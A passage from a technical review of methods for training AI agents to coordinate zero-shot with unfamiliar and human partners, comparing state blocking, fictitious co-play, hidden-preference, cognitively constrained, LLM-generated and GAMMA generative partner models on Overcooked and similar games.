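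Training doesn't reward these partners for sabotage, because they play only with copies of themselves. They can still be useless if the blocked situation is essential, such as picking up a plate. The algorithm therefore estimates how many points blocking each situation would take off the score (ΔV), and chooses which one to block with a probability proportional to exp(−βΔV). This β, which is unrelated to the weight of mixed-play, rises from 0 to 1 during training, so all situations are equally likely to be chosen at first. By the end, a situation with a ΔV of 3 points is about 5% as likely to be chosen as one with a ΔV of 0.

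The first test was a game in which four agents start in the middle of a grid and have to cover four goals. There are 24 ways to assign the agents to the goals, all equally good. Self-play agents scored 990 with agents from their own run but 77 with agents from other runs. With agents from other runs, fictitious co-play scored 236 and state blocking scored 957. Kang and colleagues used ten self-play runs for fictitious co-play, which can represent at most ten of the 24 assignments if each run settles on one.

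In the study with people, 40 participants each played 35 one-minute games, one for every combination of seven methods and five kitchens. They did not know which method they were playing with, and the order varied between participants. State blocking scored highest in all five kitchens (p < 0.001). Its agents also had the fewest collisions per delivery, and participants rated them highest for coordination. In one example from Counter Circuit, a person passed an ingredient across the counter. The self-play agent ignored it and ran into the person, while the state-blocking agent took it and delivered the soup.

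The size of the advantage is uncertain for two reasons. Kang and colleagues tuned the penalty and the number of blocked situations for each kitchen, but list a single setting for each rival method. Their method also uses two features from E3T, random partner actions and a prediction of the partner's next move. Without the prediction, the cross-play score in Coordination Ring fell from 316 to 193. Blocking matters more than the prediction, since the score fell to 98 when the cooperator trained without the blocked partners.

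The method is most likely to fail when two conventions involve the same situations. For example, a slow cook and a fast one may visit exactly the same places, so blocking any of those places would not turn one into the other.

### How the older methods compare now

Kang and colleagues also retrained several older methods, which gives a recent comparison under roughly equal conditions. The table lists cooperators' scores with agents from other runs of the same method. The generative partners are those of Liang and colleagues.

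| Method | Four goals | Coordination Ring | Average over five kitchens | Training time per kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 77 | 41 | 154 | 1 h 33 min |
| Fictitious co-play | 236 | 166 | 224 | 3 h 12 min |
| Maximum Entropy Population | 128 | 143 | 108 | 2 h 42 min |
| Generative partners | 146 | 142 | 153 | 6 h 33 min |
| State blocking | 957 | 316 | 279 | 2 h 27 min |

Fictitious co-play performs well for a method from 2021, and may do better when trained as its designers intended. Kang and colleagues saved its partners after 10, 20 and 30 million steps and included no untrained ones. In the original experiments, agents trained for a billion steps, and training with unfinished copies accounted for more than half of the deliveries with the human proxy. In tests with people, however, both Jha and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues found that fictitious co-play scored lower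 than training in varied kitchens.

The low average for Maximum Entropy Population comes largely from Asymmetric Advantages, where it scored 64 and plain self-play scored 499. Such a low score in an easy kitchen suggests unsuitable settings, and the population had only four members. In 2026, Sheng and Paleja's steering method also beat it in some kitchens when paired with people. Maximum Entropy Population is still useful for generating training data. Chaudhary and colleagues trained their own model on games generated with its partners, because those partners had worked best for Liang and colleagues.

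In 2025, Chaudhary and colleagues' agent outperformed five methods, including CoMeDi, when partnered with people. In a one-move game, they found that both CoMeDi and Maximum Entropy Population got stuck on some of the good solutions or gave them the wrong weight. Kang and colleagues did not compare state blocking with CoMeDi, LIPO or TrajeDi.

### Choosing among the methods

Training time matters little when choosing among these methods, because none of the main candidates needs more than a few hours per kitchen on modern hardware. Sarkar and colleagues needed about three hours per configuration for CoMeDi. The methods differ more in how much work the designer must do and in what can go wrong.

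| Method | Cost in practice | What the designer can control | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play | All runs can train at the same time | Number of runs and which copies to keep | Most runs find the same convention |
| TrajeDi and Maximum Entropy Population | Several trial populations to find a good weight | Weight of the bonus | Partners differ in ways that do not matter |
| LIPO and CoMeDi | CoMeDi's partners train one after another, and each plays with all earlier ones | Number of partners and the weights of cross-play and mixed-play | Sabotage |
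| State blocking | Separate tuning for each kitchen | Size of the penalty and number of blocked situations | Partners that avoid something essential, or conventions that no block can produce |

Fictitious co-play is a sensible first choice because it needs no new reward and all its partners train only to score well. The designer can then pair the trained agents with each other. If every pair scores about as well as each agent does with a copy of itself, the training runs have probably all produced the same convention, and more runs are unlikely to help.

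State blocking is a good next step when the missing conventions involve different routes or places. CoMeDi may be better when the missing conventions involve who does which job, because it depends on the score rather than on where the cooks go. With either method, the designer should also keep some partly trained versions of the partners to represent beginners. CoMeDi's set for Coordination Ring included no beginners, since all eight partners delivered between 4.9 and 6.0 soups when paired with copies of themselves.

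Anyone who uses CoMeDi should also check its partners for sabotage after training. One test is to start games from positions that other pairs reached and see whether each partner still cooks with its copy. This test is a form of mixed-play, so it also misses free signals, and the designer has to watch games with unfamiliar partners as well. If there is no time for that, fictitious co-play is safer, because duplicate partners waste practice games, while a saboteur can teach the cooperator to look for a signal that no person will give.

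## Simulated partners built from knowledge about people

The methods so far all produce partners that aim for a high score when playing with copies of themselves. People may care about other things as well, react slowly, or have a favourite routine that earns fewer points. A designer can build such traits into a partner by giving it preferences of its own, by limiting how fast it reacts and how well it sees, or by describing a strategy in words and having a language model turn it into a player. These approaches require correct assumptions about people, from either the designer or the language model, but no recordings of joint games.

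### Hidden preferences

*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a kitchen called Distant Tomato. The cooks can make soup from three onions or three tomatoes, but tomato soup takes much more walking. Every partner that fictitious co-play produced made only onion soup, so the cooperator learned nothing else. When its partner started a tomato soup, the cooperator added onions to the pot, which made the soup worthless. Further training runs are unlikely to produce a partner that makes tomato soup, because it is a worse plan under the game's scoring.

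Their method, hidden-utility self-play, gives each partner a private reward.

1. List events that a person might like or dislike, such as picking up a plate or putting a tomato in a pot.
2. Draw a random weight for each event. A positive weight means that the partner likes the event.
3. Train the partner to maximise its weighted total, together with a teammate that maximises the ordinary score and cannot see the weights.
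4. Repeat this with new weights, and remove partners that behave alike.
5. Train the cooperator with the remaining partners, using only the ordinary score.

If φ_k is the number of times event k happens in a time step and w_k is its weight, the partner's reward for that step is

$$R_w=\sum_k w_k\,\phi_k$$

If a meeting at C in the meeting game earned only half a point, self-play would seldom settle on C. But a partner with a weight of 1 on the ordinary score and a private bonus of 2 points for each round at C would always go there, because meeting at A or B would give it only 1 point. A cooperator trained with this partner would learn to meet it at C for half a point per round instead of waiting elsewhere and scoring nothing.

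Different weights often lead to the same behaviour, so step 4 compares how often each event happens when a partner plays. For a set S of partners, the diversity is

$$ED(S)=\sum_{i,j\in S}\sum_k c_k\,\big|EC_k^{(i)}-EC_k^{(j)}\big|$$

where EC is the expected count of an event and c_k puts rare and common events on a similar scale. The algorithm starts with a random partner and keeps adding the one that raises this total the most. Suppose one partner picks up 20 onions and 2 plates per game, another 18 onions and 3 plates, and another 2 onions and 15 plates. With every c_k set to 1, the first two differ by only 3, while the plate carrier differs from them by 31 and 28. If the algorithm starts with either onion carrier, it adds the plate carrier next.

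Yu and colleagues trained 36 partners with random weights, kept 18, and added 18 partners from Zhao and colleagues' Maximum Entropy Population. Keeping all 36 made the population larger but lowered the cooperator's score with human proxies in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. Leaving out the Maximum Entropy partners lowered the score in Counter Circuit. Partners with private preferences therefore seem to work better alongside ordinary partners than in place of them. They also make training less stable, and training broke down in three of the five kitchens when too few games ran in parallel.

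#### What private rewards can represent

Yu and colleagues prove that any policy that doesn't adapt to its partner is optimal for some private reward. The proof sets the reward for each action according to how often the person takes it. For example, if someone in the meeting game goes to A in 80% of rounds and to B in 20%, a round at A is worth ln(0.80/0.20), or 1.39 points, more than a round at B. When the entropy of the person's choices is added as a bonus for randomness, the best policy goes to A with probability e^1.39/(e^1.39 + 1) = 0.80.

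This reward restates the person's habits in another form, so the proof doesn't help find them. The method uses only weighted sums of listed events, and the proof doesn't show that such sums can produce every policy. Yu and colleagues mainly list interactions with objects and events that earn points. Nothing in that list distinguishes a cook who moves clockwise from one who moves counterclockwise, so the random weights cannot reward one direction over the other. The partner networks also have no memory, so they cannot represent a person who gives up on a plan after the cooperator has ignored it twice.

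#### Results with scripts and people

Yu and colleagues tested the cooperators with scripted partners that have strong preferences and differ from every partner used in training.

| Kitchen and scripted partner | Fictitious co-play | Maximum Entropy Population | Hidden preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant Tomato: keeps putting tomatoes in the pot | 15.6 | 20.1 | 277.9 |
| Distant Tomato: divides its time between tomatoes and deliveries | 177.9 | 180.4 | 234.6 |
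| Counter Circuit: keeps leaving plates on the counters | 57.0 | 53.0 | 78.5 |
| Coordination Ring: keeps leaving onions on the counters | 109.1 | 124.0 | 121.2 |
| Many Orders: divides its time between tomatoes and deliveries | 329.1 | 328.1 | 324.5 |

The advantage is very large with the tomato cook and absent in the last two rows. With human proxies, the method was slightly ahead in Asymmetric Advantages and about level with Maximum Entropy Population in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the proxies' paths, which covered only a small part of those that people took. The scripts may instead favour the method, because the same researchers chose both the preferences in the scripts and the events in the training rewards.

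The study with people is better evidence. Yu and colleagues divided 60 volunteers, aged 18 to 30, into five groups and assigned each group one kitchen. The volunteers first played freely and ranked the agents by helpfulness, then played for the highest score. After free play, they clearly preferred the agent trained with hidden preferences, although free play encourages people to try unusual things, which suits this method. When they played for points, the agent scored about the same as its rivals in Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, and significantly more in Counter Circuit.

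In Distant Tomato, some people did favour tomatoes. The agent correctly added a tomato to a partly filled tomato pot 1.41 times per game on average, and none of its three rivals did so at all. With people who preferred onions, it scored 340.3 and fictitious co-play scored 343.7, so learning to help tomato cooks barely lowered its score with onion cooks. In Many Orders, it averaged 382.5 points and the best rival averaged 323.5, mainly because the rivals tended to ignore the middle pot.

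### Human limits

In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) object that adding rewards for traits such as caution or risk-taking pushes partners into artificial roles that reflect the designer's assumptions. Their partners have the same goal as everyone else but perceive and react more like people.

The task is a version of Lunar Lander, a computer game about landing a small spacecraft between two flags. One player controls the main engine and the other controls the side thrusters, so neither can land alone. The game runs at 50 frames per second. The limits come from published research on human reactions and perception.

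| Limit | Range across partners |
|---|---|
| Average time to take in what is happening | 80–110 ms |
| Average time for a decision to reach the controls | 60–80 ms |
| Average pause before the next action | 120–150 ms |
| Smallest noticeable change in speed | 7–11% |
| Smallest noticeable change in tilt | 4.5–8% |

Each partner has its own averages, and its delays vary from one action to the next, with an occasional slow reaction. A partner has to hold a button for at least 80 ms. A single random number sets its sensitivity to speed and tilt, so a partner that is good at judging one is also good at judging the other.

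The partner sees the old value until the change is large enough to notice. With a threshold of 10%, a craft falling at 10 units still appears to fall at 10 until its speed reaches 9 or 11, so small changes add up until the partner notices them. Near zero, 10% of the speed is tiny, so Simmons and colleagues set a minimum threshold to prevent superhuman precision during the landing.

They trained 45 such partners to land alone with both controls and then froze them. During the cooperator's training, it operated the main engine while a randomly chosen partner operated the side thrusters. The cooperator had already learned to fly from a solo agent, so this training could focus on working with others.

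#### How human the play looks

To check the partners, Simmons and colleagues had 20 people from their department and among their colleagues play ten solo games each. The 45 constrained partners and 45 unconstrained agents played from the same starting conditions. The researchers then compared 22 features, such as the length of button presses and the final tilt, using the energy distance between two groups of players:

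$$\mathcal{E}(X,Y)=2\,\mathbb{E}|X-Y|-\mathbb{E}|X-X'|-\mathbb{E}|Y-Y'|$$

X and X′ are two random players from one group, and Y and Y′ are two from the other. The subtraction removes the variation within each group, so a varied group doesn't automatically look distant. The constrained partners were 4.12 from the human group, and the unconstrained agents were 7.41 from it. Two random halves of the human group were 1.19 apart on average, but with only ten people in each half, the distance ranged from 0.57 to 3.03 in 95% of the splits.

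The constrained partners behaved more like people than the unconstrained agents did, but clear differences remained. People pressed a side thruster 0.94 times per second, the constrained partners 1.62 times and the unconstrained agents 6.12 times. People took 286 ms to correct a tilt, while the constrained partners took only 131 ms, possibly because they still receive an exact reading of how fast the craft is turning, from which they could work out its true angle. The constrained partners also left both controls alone 31% of the time, compared with about 45% for both people and unconstrained agents.

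For training, the variation between partners matters as much as their average, and the constrained partners varied much less than people did. People held the main engine for 562 ms on average, with a standard deviation of 171 ms between players. The constrained partners held it for 353 ms on average, with a standard deviation of 49 ms. Narrow ranges of delay do not seem enough to reproduce the range of human playing styles.

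#### Cross-play results

Simmons and colleagues compared their cooperator with three others. The first, trained by fictitious co-play, also had 45 partners, made up of 15 self-play agents at three skill levels each. The second came from a population of 46 agents, each of which trained with the other 45. The third trained with a single partner that learned alongside it. All four cooperators then played with new partners from every group.

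| Source of training partners | New partners of the same kind | The other three kinds | Average over all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human limits | 203.4 | 266.6 | 250.8 |
| Population of 46 agents | 277.9 | 242.9 | 251.7 |
| Fictitious co-play | 280.1 | 232.6 | 244.4 |
| One partner learning alongside | 242.7 | 222.7 | 227.7 |

Simmons and colleagues emphasise that only their cooperator did not lose points with unfamiliar kinds of partner. They acknowledge that constrained partners were the hardest for every cooperator, so the one that trained with them started from a low score and then met easier partners. On partners unfamiliar to both cooperators being compared, theirs scored 4.5 points below the one from the population of 46 and 4.0 above fictitious co-play, but neither difference was statistically significant. Training with slow, imprecise partners did not make the cooperator worse with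 competent ones, but it gave no general advantage.

Scores varied far more among constrained partners (standard deviation above 100 points) than among the others (7 to 29). Some constrained partners may just be worse at steering, so the variation does not show that they need many different responses. Simmons and colleagues have not yet run their planned study of the cooperators with people.

Limits of this kind also don't explain which convention a person prefers. In the meeting game, someone who starts at B and follows a cooperator that stays at A would join it in round 2. If they noticed its choices one round late, they would arrive in round 3 and the pair would score 8 instead of 9. A longer delay would lower the score further but would never make anyone prefer C.

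### Strategies described in words

A designer can also use a language model, trained on a great deal of text about people, to suggest how they might play. *LLM-Assisted Semantically Diverse Teammate Generation for Efficient Multi-agent Coordination* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called SemDiv. In each round, a language model describes a new way of coordinating and writes a reward function for it, and reinforcement learning trains a teammate with that reward. If the teammate is meaningful, new and true to its description, the agents learn a policy for working with it. When they meet an unfamiliar teammate, they choose the most suitable of these policies by reasoning in words.

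Li and colleagues tested SemDiv in four games, each with five unfamiliar teammates, and report better coordination than with earlier methods. They also found behaviours that the earlier methods could not reach. However, a reward function can fail to produce the intended behaviour. For example, a cook that earns a bonus for every plate it picks up may learn to pick up and put down the same plate repeatedly.

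#### From description to program

POPGEN, the method of Teiletche and colleagues, avoids the reward function and has the language model write the partner's program directly. It has two stages. To produce descriptions, the model

1. reads an account of the game and proposes many more strategies than needed, such as a cook who concentrates on taking onions to the pot;
2. states how probable each proposal is, a technique meant to prevent it from offering only the most typical ideas; and
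3. selects the best proposals from the whole list.

To turn each description into a partner,

1. the model writes a program that chooses the partner's actions;
2. the program plays several games from different starting positions;
3. a model that can read images judges whether each game matches the description;
4. another model suggests corrections; and
5. the cycle repeats until enough games match or the attempts run out.

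The share of matching games is called adherence. If 6 out of 10 games match, it is 0.6.

When the model generated probabilities but skipped the later selection, its strategies were about as diverse as POPGEN's, but their average quality rating was 12.03 out of 15 instead of 12.74. POPGEN's diversity was 30% higher and its quality 6% lower than those of SemDiv, which gives the model all its earlier ideas before it generates another.

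Teiletche and colleagues then gave both methods of building partners the same descriptions. Programs had an average adherence of 0.66, compared with 0.43 for partners trained with written reward functions. The gap was widest in a foraging game (0.61 and 0.13). The procedure may account for some of this lead, because the model revises its programs to satisfy the same kind of judge that later measures adherence. But cooperators trained with the programs also scored higher in all four games, and the judge was not used to calculate those scores.

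Programs can easily represent partners that respond to what happens. In the meeting game, the rule "return to the last place where we met, and otherwise try the next one" takes only a few lines of code. A motor habit, such as hesitating slightly before each turn, is harder to put into words, so it is less likely to appear in the descriptions.

#### How robust the cooperators were

Scores with the most difficult partner rose from near 0 once cooperators trained with three or more strategies. Teiletche and colleagues generated five separate populations of each size, so this rise does not depend on one lucky set of descriptions. They suggest that a larger set is more likely to include someone who resembles a new partner.

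The main comparison used scripted partners whose strategies Teiletche and colleagues chose without a language model. The table gives the average score with the most difficult of these partners and the standard deviations over five runs.

| Game | POPGEN | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting at one of four landmarks | 1.41 ± 0.89 | CoMeDi, 1.40 ± 0.52 |
| Foraging together | 0.76 ± 0.16 | Fictitious co-play, 0.73 ± 0.08 |
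| Hunting small prey alone or large prey together | 1.33 ± 0.13 | Fictitious co-play, 1.07 ± 0.14 |
| Overcooked | 31.2 ± 44.6 | CoMeDi, 11.2 ± 0.5 |

The difference is clear only in the hunting game. The high Overcooked average comes mostly from one run. A standard deviation of 44.6 is possible only if one of the five runs scored above 80, which leaves an average below 20 for the other four. A designer who trains a single cooperator could easily get one of the weaker ones.

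In Overcooked, POPGEN's cooperators learned to change roles, fetching onions when their partner handled plates and vice versa. Across all the test partners, they split their work almost evenly between filling pots, starting them, collecting soup and serving it. Cooperators trained with fictitious co-play never put an onion in a pot, because their training partners had nearly always done this for them.

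Teiletche and colleagues did not run any tests with people. Their test partners are more independent of the training partners than a second POPGEN population would be, but they still represent the researchers' ideas of how a cook might behave.

### Does a language model know how people vary?

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares people with language models in a game about companies racing to develop AI. In each round, two players choose between safe development, which moves them forward by 1, and unsafe development, which moves them forward by 1.5 and pays more. The race ends at a random time after at least five rounds. The leader wins a prize but may lose everything, and this risk grows with the share of unsafe choices.

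The study compared the first five rounds of 340 human games with 60 games from each of seven models. An algorithm sorted the games into eleven patterns and left 12.9% unsorted. All eleven patterns occurred among people, but 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three patterns and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two, so small models are not the only ones with a narrow range.

Two groups can behave similarly on average but contain different mixes of players. People chose unsafe development 56% of the time and GPT-5.4-nano 54%, but over half of that model's games fitted none of the eleven patterns. In another analysis, Pham and colleagues sorted 341 people into four rough types and assigned the models' games to the nearest type.

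| Type | People | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano | Gemini-3-Flash | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious starters | 39.0% | 99.2% | 51.7% | 1.7% | 66.7% |
| Aggressive starters and reciprocators | 49.9% | 0% | 33.3% | 78.3% | 33.3% |
| Catch-up players | 5.6% | 0% | 3.3% | 20.0% | 0% |
| Persisters | 5.6% | 0.8% | 11.7% | 0% | 0% |

This is evidence against using many runs of one model as a substitute for many people. It is weaker evidence against POPGEN or SemDiv, because these models played without instructions to differ from one another. It is also unsurprising that 340 people vary more than one model does across 60 games. In addition, the players in this game compete rather than cooperate.

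Instructions can greatly widen the range of a model's behaviour. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development in 5.9% of its turns as leader when its prompt described a very cautious executive, and in 63.2% when it described a bold one. In *Algorithmic Prompt Generation for Diverse Human-like Teaming and Communication*, Srikanth, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) searched automatically for prompts that make teams of language models behave in different ways, and these teams reproduced trends found in data on human teams. A model may therefore be able to imitate many kinds of people even if it seldom does so without such instructions.

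A language model simulating a human partner may make mistakes that a person would not. Hayler and colleagues found that language models matched people's scores and strategies in one coordination task but occasionally failed in ways that people probably would not. Pham and colleagues found that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules of the race correctly in 97.4% of cases but worked out the next state of the game correctly in only 22.2%. A partner that makes strange moves because it misjudges the state of the game is a poor model of a person with unusual preferences.

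#### Players with personalities

*CollabBench* (2026) introduces simulated players based on the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Each trait can be low, medium or high, which gives 243 combinations. Several language models play these characters, partly so that the tendencies of one model don't dominate. An algorithm then groups similar stretches of play, and a language model writes a profile of the thinking and actions in each group.

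To choose among the profiles, one language model plays according to each profile while another looks for contradictions between the profile, the player's reasoning and its actions. Each contradiction carries a penalty of 1 to 5 points, depending on how serious it is. Human experts then do a final check of the profiles with the best scores.

Playing with these characters made the tasks harder. In a household task, teams needed 9.3% more steps than teams without personalities, and in a cooking game their scores were 23.1% lower. Training with the characters improved the agents' efficiency by 19.5%. The simulated players therefore create new difficulties that an agent can learn to handle, but these results do not show that people create the same ones.

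The filter may even remove some realistic players. As an example of a contradiction, *CollabBench* gives a player with low openness who often sends messages. Real people are not so consistent. In Gill and colleagues' experiment, the students' test results only weakly predicted their decisions in a joint task. Someone may be shy with strangers but talk constantly in a busy kitchen. A filter that rewards consistency tends to keep players who fit the stereotype of each personality.

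### Choosing what to build in

| Approach | What it can represent | What it tends to miss | Where the designer's assumptions enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden preferences | Favourite jobs, ingredients and objects, even if they cost points | Habits that involve none of the listed events, and reactions to earlier rounds | The list of events and the range of weights |
| Human limits | Slow reactions, coarse perception and clumsy control | Preferences and conventions | Which limits to include, and for which people |
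| Strategies in words | Roles, routines and responses to a partner | Habits that are hard to describe or that the model never suggests | The prompt, and the model's idea of what is realistic |

Simulating hidden preferences has the best evidence so far, because Yu and colleagues tested their cooperators with people and found the expected benefit in kitchens with a real choice of recipe. Simulating human limits is more useful when timing matters, as in steering a vehicle or carrying furniture. A designer would need different delays for an elderly user than those measured in young adults. Written strategies are quick to try, and a designer can read the list and ask people who know the task what is missing.

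The approaches can also be combined, though none of these studies tried it. For example, a tomato cook could have slow reactions, and a language model could suggest events for the list of hidden preferences. But making every partner slow would leave the cooperator unprepared for quick ones.

Whichever approach a designer uses, the number of partners of each kind is mostly arbitrary. Random weights may produce a tomato cook in a third of the draws when only one person in fifty prefers tomatoes, or the reverse. The designer has to watch people play to find out how common a habit is and to discover habits that nobody thought to build in.

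## Partner models learned from human play

Recordings of people playing together contain habits that no designer thought to program into a simulated partner, but a recording can't react to the cooperator. Designers therefore train a model on the recordings and use it to choose the partner's actions in new games. The simplest such model is a behaviour-cloned policy. Newer models are designed to imitate many different people without blending them into one.

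### One clone for everybody

In the meeting game, a clone that can't remember earlier rounds has three probabilities to set, and training looks for the values that maximise

$$0.70\ln q_A+0.25\ln q_B+0.05\ln q_C$$

The best values are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, so cloning produces the same pooled partner as averaging all the rounds. No person ever changes places between rounds, but this partner does so with probability 1 − (0.70² + 0.25² + 0.05²) = 0.445, or about four times in a ten-round game.

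Giving the clone a memory would solve the problem here, because the first round reveals which kind of player it is imitating. In a kitchen, though, a cook who moves clockwise and one who moves counterclockwise may start with the same moves. Even a clone with a memory then picks a direction by chance when the routes divide, and the designer has no way to select the rarer one.

A clone trained on a small dataset can also drift into situations that its training never covered, as a cooperator can, and its actions there are little better than guesses. The 15 human recordings of Counter Circuit, for example, last about 1,200 steps each, so they contain some 36,000 decisions by individual players.

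More data doesn't fully cure this. Dizdarević and colleagues had over 100,000 two-player games of Hanabi and still found it necessary to improve their clones, because cloning alone copes badly with unseen situations. They let each clone practise with a copy of itself while penalising it for drifting away from human play. Training minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{score}}+\lambda\,D_{KL}\big(\mu_{\text{clone}}\,\|\,\mu\big)$$

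where L_score is the usual reinforcement-learning loss, D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the original clone and the new policy μ, and λ sets the balance between them. With λ = 0 the policy only pursues points, and with λ = 1 it only imitates. Dizdarević and colleagues built these policies for testing, but a designer could also train with them. The practice may remove some of the mistakes that a cooperator needs to see, and it still produces one policy for everybody.

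Clones also adapt less than people do. The Overcooked clones of Carroll and colleagues have no memory, so they can't take into account that the cooperator has blocked the same doorway three times. The Hanabi clones have a memory and can respond to an unexpected move, but they have learned only how people in the recorded games responded to each other.

### A model with a dial for each way of playing

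Liang and colleagues address the averaging problem with GAMMA (Generative Agent Modeling for Multi-agent Adaptation). It uses a *variational autoencoder*, which consists of two networks trained together, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes a recorded game τ and summarises one player's style in a latent vector z of 16 numbers, giving a mean and a standard deviation for each number instead of an exact value. The decoder takes z and everything the player has seen and done so far, and predicts the player's next action.

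Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid\tau)}\Big[\sum_{t}\ln p(a_t\mid z,\tau_{<t})\Big]-\beta\,D_{KL}\big(q(z\mid\tau)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)\Big]$$

- The outer 𝔼 is an average over recorded games.
- The inner 𝔼 is an average over vectors drawn from q(z | τ), the encoder's output for that game.
- The sum is ordinary behaviour cloning with z as an extra input. An action to which the decoder gave a probability of 0.9 adds −0.11, and one to which it gave 0.1 adds −2.30.
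- The divergence is a penalty. It measures how far the encoder's output is from 𝒩(0, I), the standard normal distribution, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for each number.
- β sets the weight of the penalty.

(Liang and colleagues print a plus sign in front of the penalty, which would reward the encoder for moving away from the standard normal. Chaudhary and colleagues, who use the same kind of model, print the minus sign.)

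For a single number with mean m and standard deviation s, the penalty is ½(m² + s² − ln s² − 1). It is 0 for a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and 0.82 for a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Without the penalty, the encoder could give each game its own remote point, and the decoder would not be trained on the points in between. If β is too large, every game gets the same encoding, z carries no information, and the result is a single behaviour-cloned model with memory. Liang and colleagues raised β gradually and in nearly all cases chose a model with a total divergence of about 32, or 2 for each number. If the encodings together fill the standard normal, the standard deviation for a single game is about 0.14, so the encoder places each game fairly precisely.

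A single number, z, is enough for the meeting game. The decoder could send the partner to A when z is below 0.52, to B when it is between 0.52 and 1.64, and to C when it is higher. A draw from the standard normal falls into these ranges with probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%. Since z is fixed for the whole game, each partner stays in one place.

To train the cooperator, GAMMA

1. draws a vector z from the standard normal;
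2. lets the decoder play a whole game as the partner μ_z with that vector;
3. updates the cooperator, but not the decoder, by reinforcement learning; and
4. draws a new vector for the next game.

The cooperator's objective is the average of V(π, μ_z) over all vectors, instead of over a fixed list of partners. Liang and colleagues expect this to cover behaviour that falls between that of known partners, since the decoder can combine those partners' habits.

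Blending two conventions doesn't always produce a workable third. In the example, a smooth decoder would give A and B similar probabilities near 0.52, and might produce the partner who switches at random. Chaudhary and colleagues checked for this problem in a one-move game. They trained a model on four cooperative strategies, and varying z moved it from one of those strategies to another without producing bad ones. That is encouraging, but a one-move game has no long routines that a partner could mix up halfway through.

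### Aiming the model at people

GAMMA can learn from human games, simulated games or both. Simulated games are far easier to get. Liang and colleagues generated 100,000 for each kitchen by pairing members of a simulated population, but collected only 38 human games for the Multi-Strategy Counter kitchen. Their human-adaptive sampling combines the two sources.

1. Train the model on the simulated games.
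2. Continue training it briefly on the human games, which is called fine-tuning.
3. Encode the human games and average the results to get a centre, z̄.
4. Train the cooperator with vectors drawn from 𝒩(z̄, I) instead of 𝒩(0, I).

Fine-tuning on so few games is risky. In an early round of tests, Liang and colleagues had 37 human recordings for the Counter Circuit kitchen and 11 for Multi-Strategy Counter. When they fine-tuned the whole model, the resulting cooperators scored 92 with people in Counter Circuit but only 34 in Multi-Strategy Counter. When they fine-tuned only the decoder, the scores were 83 and 104. They think the fully tuned model overfitted the 11 recordings, memorising them instead of learning anything general. Raising β later brought the fully tuned version to about the same level as the decoder-only one.

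#### People far from the centre

A single centre works well if people form one cluster. Suppose the simulated partners in the meeting game go to A, B and C equally often, and the model encodes those who go to A below −0.43, those who go to C above 0.43, and those who go to B in between. The average encodings are then −1.09 for A, 0 for B and 1.09 for C. If people go to A in 70% of the human recordings, B in 25% and C in 5%, the centre of those recordings is −0.71. Draws around this centre give 61% A partners, 26% B partners and 13% C partners. This is much closer to the human shares than an equal split, and still provides plenty of practice with C.

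Now suppose that half the people go to A and the other half to C. When people form separate groups like this, their average may not describe any of them. Here the centre is 0, so the sampling doesn't change, and a third of the training partners go to B, where no person goes.

The spread is also fixed at 1, regardless of how much people vary. If they are very similar, the cooperator spends much of its time on irrelevant partners. If they vary more than the simulated population did, it gets very little practice with partners like those at the edges. For example, partners whose encodings are at least 3 units from the centre in a given direction turn up in about one game in 740, or roughly 340 of 250,000 training games, and those games have to cover everyone who plays in such ways.

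A simple alternative is to pick a recorded human game at random for each practice game and draw z close to its encoding. With half the people at A and half at C, this would produce almost no B partners. Liang and colleagues did not test this method, and with only 11 recordings it might fit the cooperator too closely to a few people.

### The study with 80 people

Liang and colleagues recruited 80 people online to play one-minute games of Overcooked in Counter Circuit and Multi-Strategy Counter. They compared nine kinds of agent, presented in random order, and used five separately trained copies of each. About half the participants described themselves as novices at the game.

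| Source of training partners | Counter Circuit | Multi-Strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| GAMMA trained on fictitious co-play games | 57.9 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi | 56.9 | 27.1 |
| GAMMA trained on CoMeDi games | 72.2 | 34.7 |
| Maximum Entropy Population | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| GAMMA trained on Maximum Entropy games | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| Clone of human players | 53.5 | 85.3 |
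| GAMMA trained on human games only | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| GAMMA with human-adaptive sampling | 91.1 | 93.1 |

The best evidence for the model comes from Multi-Strategy Counter, where an agent that trained with a model of a simulated population scored 88 points and an agent that trained with the members of the same population scored 64. In Counter Circuit, the corresponding scores were 81 and 76, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.64). The model more than doubled the score of fictitious co-play in Counter Circuit and nearly doubled it in Multi-Strategy Counter. It did little for CoMeDi in Multi-Strategy Counter, where the CoMeDi population had never made tomato soup.

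The model was less successful when trained only on human games. It scored higher than the plain clone in Counter Circuit but lower in Multi-Strategy Counter, where people still rated it more favourably than the clone-trained agent. A few dozen recordings may be too few for a network to learn both how to cook and how players vary in their approach.

Some reported p-values are as small as 10⁻¹¹³, which is hard to reconcile with 80 people playing each agent once. The tests may have treated several measurements from one person as independent. The large differences are still unlikely to be chance, but the smaller ones deserve some caution. Liang and colleagues also write that human-adaptive sampling beat the best earlier methods by 60% and 43%, but the scores in their table give 20% and 9%.

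#### Human against simulated partners

Strouse and colleagues found in 2021 that agents trained with a simulated population did better than agents trained with a model cloned from human play. Liang and colleagues found the opposite in Multi-Strategy Counter, where the clone-trained agent scored 85 and the best agent trained directly with a simulated population scored 64. In Counter Circuit, the clone-trained agent did better than the one trained with fictitious co-play but much worse than the one trained with Maximum Entropy Population.

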